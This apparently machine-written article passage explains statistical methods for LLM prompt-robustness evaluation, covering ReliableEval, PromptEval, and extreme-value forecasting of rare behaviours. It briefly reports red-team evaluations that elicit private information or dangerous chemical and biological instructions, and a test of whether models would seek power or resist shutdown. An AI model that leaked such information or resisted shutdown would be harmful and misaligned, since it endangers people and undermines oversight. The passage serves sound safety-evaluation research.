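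Most importantly for extrapolation, the limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the 60 paraphrases. The model could fail on every keyword query without changing the result on those 60. In the Danish search logs, about 40% of queries were strings of keywords. If the same were true here and the limit held for the other 60% of prompts, the overall failure rate could be as high as $0.6 \times 4.9\% + 40\%$, or about 43%. Testing 3,000 paraphrases instead of 60 would lower this only to about 40%.

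The evaluator can draw from the distant population instead, because distance from the baseline prompt doesn't appear in the formula. *BEAVER* (2025) describes such a test on a population of adversarial contexts designed to make a model reveal private information. For each of five models, it concludes with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the contexts were risky. The method works as well for large changes as for small ones, but only because the researchers ran the models on prompts with large changes.

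### How ReliableEval sets the number of prompts

The 60 paraphrases concern a single item. For a whole benchmark, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, propose a way to decide how many wordings to test. Their population $S_D$ contains every meaning-preserving perturbation of a dataset $D$, all with equal probability. If $A(s)$ is the model's score under wording $s$, they want to know two moments, which are averages that describe a distribution:

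$$\mu_1 = \frac{1}{|S_D|}\sum_{s \in S_D} A(s), \qquad \mu_2 = \frac{1}{|S_D|}\sum_{s \in S_D} \left(A(s) - \mu_1\right)^2$$

These are the mean and the variance. Nobody can run every wording, so the method of moments calculates the same averages on a random sample $S'$ and uses them as estimates. Lior and colleagues call an evaluation with $n$ wordings reliable if, for both moments,

$$P\left(|\mu_i(S') - \mu_i(S_D)| > \epsilon\right) < \delta$$

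The recipe has four steps:

1. The evaluator chooses the margin $\epsilon$ and the permitted chance of exceeding it, $\delta$. Lior and colleagues suggest 0.01 and 0.1, so the estimated mean accuracy should be within one percentage point of the true mean at least 90% of the time.
2. The evaluator defines the population by listing what may vary, such as the instructions, the output format and the solved examples.
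3. The evaluator runs one fairly cheap reference model on a large number of wordings (they used 100) and treats the moments over all of them as the truth. For each smaller number $n$, the evaluator checks how far the moments of subsets of size $n$ deviate from this. The required number, $n^*$, is the smallest $n$ for which the 95th percentile of the deviations is no larger than $\epsilon$.
4. The evaluator draws $n^*$ wordings, runs every model on them, and reports the distribution of scores, for example as a box plot.

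Step 3 is slightly stricter than the definition because it allows only 5% of the subsets to miss the margin. But it can still give a number that is much too small. The subsets come from the same 100 wordings that are treated as the truth, so the deviation has to reach zero at $n = 100$, even if those 100 represent the population badly.

If accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 points across wordings, an evaluator needs about $(1.96 \times 4)^2 \approx 61$ wordings to be within one point of the population mean 95% of the time, but step 3 would give about 39. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the evaluator needs about 384, but step 3 would give about 80. The evaluator can easily check the required number by calculating the standard deviation from the 100 wordings and using it in the same formula.

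The suggested margin of 0.01 also hardly restricts the variance. A standard deviation of 4 points is a variance of 0.0016, and the margin is about six times as large, so any estimate of the standard deviation from 0 to almost 11 points would count as reliable.

Lior and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The models' score ranges often overlapped, so someone could support almost any ranking by choosing the wording. The number of wordings required depended on both the model and the benchmark. The small Llama 3.1 8B needed at least as many as Llama 3.3 70B, which suggests using a small model to set $n^*$. But this comparison covered only one pair of related models, and a small model from another family could be less sensitive to wording than the model under test.

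Treating all wordings as equally likely is also a choice that affects the mean. If the evaluator's list contains 10 paraphrases and 990 formatting variants, the formatting variants get 99% of the weight. Lior and colleagues leave other distributions to future work.

The mean and standard deviation of accuracy across wordings limit how many wordings, including untested ones, can score far below the mean. By a standard inequality, at most $1/(1+k^2)$ of any population is $k$ or more standard deviations below the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. If mean accuracy is 80% and the standard deviation is 4 points, at most 3.8% of the wordings can have an accuracy of 60% or lower. In practice, however, the evaluator has only estimates of the mean and standard deviation.

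### How PromptEval shares information between prompts

Testing 40 wordings in this way means running the whole benchmark 40 times. An earlier method, PromptEval, needs far fewer runs. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, start from the same grid of grades $s_{ij}$ as PromptSensiScore, fill in a small part of it, and estimate the rest with a statistical model. The simplest version is the Rasch model, which psychometricians use to analyse exams:

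$$P(s_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ measures how well template $j$ works, and $\beta_i$ measures how difficult question $i$ is. Each grade provides information about both. Suppose the model answers two questions under each of two templates and gets all four right. If the first template's questions were hard and the second's were easy, the first template gets a higher $\theta$. PromptEval estimates which questions are hard from the results under all the other templates.

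The evaluator spreads the tests about evenly across templates and across questions, then fits the parameters, which takes seconds on a laptop. A template's estimated accuracy is the average, over all the questions, of its real grades where it was tested and the predicted probabilities of a correct answer where it wasn't. If the model got 4 of 5 questions right with a template, and the predictions for the other 245 average 0.70, the template's estimated accuracy is $(4 + 245 \times 0.70)/250$, or 70.2%.

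Sorting these estimates gives the quantiles. About one template in twenty has an estimated accuracy at or below the 5% quantile. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest using this quantile to measure what a user who knows nothing about writing prompts might get, and the 95% quantile to measure what an expert might get.

The PromptEval paper tested its method on 15 open models, using MMLU's 57 subjects and 100 templates. Running the full grid gave the true quantiles for comparison. The smallest sample was 200 grades per subject, less than 1% of the grid. This is two questions per template, so a simple average for each template could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. PromptEval did much better than these averages and often estimated the median accurately. The paper's main claim is that an evaluator can estimate quantiles across 100 MMLU templates with only as many grades as it takes to run two templates in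 full. Extreme quantiles usually required more grades, including the low ones, which matter most for robustness.

Under the Rasch model, a template that works better than another on one item works better on all of them. Sadrieh's results contradict this assumption, because no fixed ranking of templates could explain 54% of the brittleness of individual items. PromptEval may therefore estimate a template's average accuracy well but mispredict which answers flip. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that their estimates converge on the true quantiles as the grid grows, but the proof assumes the statistical model is correct.

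More advanced versions predict $\theta_j$ from the template's sentence embedding or from features such as the number of line breaks. They were generally more accurate, and in principle they could predict $\theta_j$ for a template that nobody has run. But this would again require an assumption about how results change with distance, namely that $\theta$ depends on the embedding in the same way far from the tested templates as near them.

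PromptEval takes the pool of templates as given, and Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the pool becomes "the key challenge". For an experiment on judge models, they generated 10,000 judging prompts with ChatGPT and cut them to 100 by deleting prompts that were too similar to each other. The ranking of the four models judged changed under 36% of those prompts. This pool was deliberately varied, so a random sample of the 10,000 prompts might have given a lower percentage.

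### What researchers have built on PromptEval

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) replaces the Rasch model with one that ignores differences in question difficulty. The new model gives each prompt its own success rate and assumes that these rates follow a mixture of Beta distributions, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. On PromptEval's data, the error in the estimated distribution was on average 46% lower than with the version of PromptEval that doesn't use embeddings or other features. With 300 grades on MMLU, the error was 3.7 points instead of 8.5. The versions of PromptEval that use such features were still more accurate on one of the three benchmarks and with larger budgets on MMLU.

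Other work is about choosing the best prompt. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the top-ranked prompt frequently changes between evaluations, especially on small budgets. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) corrects the score of a prompt that was selected for scoring highest, because part of that score is usually luck.

The same luck can distort a robustness score. Suppose that 100 templates all have a true accuracy of 80%, and an evaluator tests each on 100 randomly drawn questions. The best one will score about 90% by chance. If the evaluator uses it as the baseline prompt and keeps that score, accuracy will seem to drop by about ten points even under a harmless perturbation. A line through those two results would then wrongly predict a further decline. Testing the chosen template again on new questions avoids the problem.

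### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

An evaluator may test a few hundred prompts for a system that will receive millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* for predicting how bad the worst of a large number of prompts will be from a much smaller sample. They start with each prompt's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a reply to it shows some unwanted behaviour. A prompt with a probability of 0.5% will usually look harmless if an evaluator runs it once, but that probability still helps predict how bad other prompts might be.

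They convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually high or low values, suggests that under certain conditions the highest scores follow a straight line:

$$\ln \frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b$$

where one query in $n$ has a score of at least $\psi$. Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend the line to larger $n$.

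Suppose the line implies that the worst query in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 1%, which is a score of −1.53, and that the score rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in $n$. The worst query in 10,000 would then score −1.03, a probability of about 6%, and the worst in 100,000 would score −0.53, or about 18%. A behaviour that was rare even for the worst query in the evaluation would be fairly common for the worst query after release.

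The main test used queries for instructions on making dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. Their method fits a line to the highest scores. They compared its forecasts with those from a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

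| Measure | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst query (powers of ten) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the share of queries above a risk threshold (powers of ten) | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was still below 0.02.

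In another test, closer to a robustness check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave a model different jobs and personalities, and the model then answered questions about whether it would seek power or resist being shut down. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal model. When no system prompt in the evaluation had pushed that probability above one half, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the method's advantage was smaller where a forecast is most useful.

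The method could also help with the rare bad paraphrases that a small robustness check misses. An evaluator might use 1,000 paraphrases to forecast the worst of 100,000, as long as the same generator produces them all. Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries have the same distribution, and say they study only changes in the number of queries. If one real prompt in 10,000 came from a completely different group, an evaluation of 1,000 would have about a 90% chance of including none of them. In that case, the ten highest scores would contain no information about that group.

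Other methods for rare events also extrapolate along something other than perturbation size. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* predicts the results of many attempts at the same questions. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of solving a problem and solves it five times out of five. A naive estimate of its success rate would be 100%, which implies that it will succeed 60 times in a row, but the true chance of this is 4.6%. By estimating the distribution of success rates across all questions, Tironi and colleagues reduced the average error for 60 attempts from 13.7 to 1.4 points on a set of 3,600 graduate-level questions.

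*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a given query produces a harmful reply. It samples from deliberately unsafe versions of the model, which produce such replies more often, and corrects for the difference. It can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) look for prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive replies. They draw random prompts, keep those with the most extreme replies, make small changes to them, and repeat with a higher threshold. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about one in a thousand.

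| Work | What it extends | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Tironi and colleagues | Number of attempts | The model and the population of questions |
| *Estimating Tail Risks* | Rarity of the reply | The query |
| Jones and colleagues | Number of queries | The distribution of queries |
| Eshra and colleagues | Severity of the behaviour | The distribution of prompts |

Eshra and colleagues use a second language model to define their prompt population, and its token embeddings determine which prompts are likely. When they replaced this second model with another, the estimated risks changed substantially for the same model under test. They warn against reading the probabilities as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

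### Testing an extrapolation on a size held back

An evaluator who wants to extrapolate to larger perturbations can at least test whether the extrapolation works. Jones and colleagues tested theirs, which was in the number of queries, by fitting the line on a small set and checking it against a larger one. The procedure below applies the same idea to perturbation size. It is our own synthesis, not an established protocol.

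1. Before running anything, the evaluator fixes the distance measure, the perturbation families, the way of generating prompts, the grader and the number of runs.
2. The evaluator chooses at least four sizes, for example typing errors in 2%, 4%, 8% and 16% of words, and draws a random sample of prompts at each size. Someone checks that the answer key is still valid at the largest size.
3. The evaluator runs the model on the baseline prompt and at all sizes except the largest, then fits a curve whose general form was part of the plan.
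4. The evaluator writes down a prediction for the largest size, with an interval.
5. The evaluator runs the largest size and compares the error with that of a simple rule, which predicts no change from the largest size used in the fit.
6. The report gives both errors and the largest size tested, separately for each family.

The comparison in step 5 matters because a fitted curve can easily predict worse than no curve. We apply this comparison to the five models in the earlier table from Sun and colleagues, who inserted sentences with numbers into arithmetic problems. The errors below are in percentage points, and we again assume that the largest size is eight sentences. We calculated the accuracy with three sentences from the rounded predictions in the earlier table.

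| Model | Line from original and one sentence | No change from one sentence | Line from one and three sentences | No change from three sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50 | 17 | 5 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | at least 57 | 20 | 19 | 9 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 30 | 39 | 13 | 32 |

With only one perturbed size, predicting no change is more accurate than the line for four of the five models. With two perturbed sizes, the line is clearly better for two models and clearly worse for one. The differences for the OpenAI models are too small to matter. This test was easier than the procedure requires, because we already knew the results when we chose which points to fit.

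The test needs enough data to distinguish the two predictions. If the curve predicts 88% and the simple rule predicts 90%, the evaluator has to measure accuracy to within about one point, which takes roughly 3,500 independent trials. Prompts based on the same item aren't independent, so if the evaluator uses several per item, more trials are needed. With fewer, the evaluator may have to report that the data can't show whether the curve predicts any better than the simple rule.

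A single correct prediction may also be luck. The evaluator can get more predictions from the same data by fitting the curve to changes of up to 4% to predict the score at 8%, then fitting it to changes of up to 8% to predict the score at 16%. If the evaluator changes the form of the curve after seeing the result at 16%, the new curve needs to be tested on a new size of change or a new set of items, because the evaluator used the old result to choose it.

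A successful test directly supports the prediction only up to the largest change tested. Testing the curve at a 16% change requires measuring accuracy there, so the evaluator no longer needs the prediction at that size. A correct prediction at 16% is some evidence that the curve will also work at 32%, but a model whose accuracy collapses at 20% would have passed the same test.
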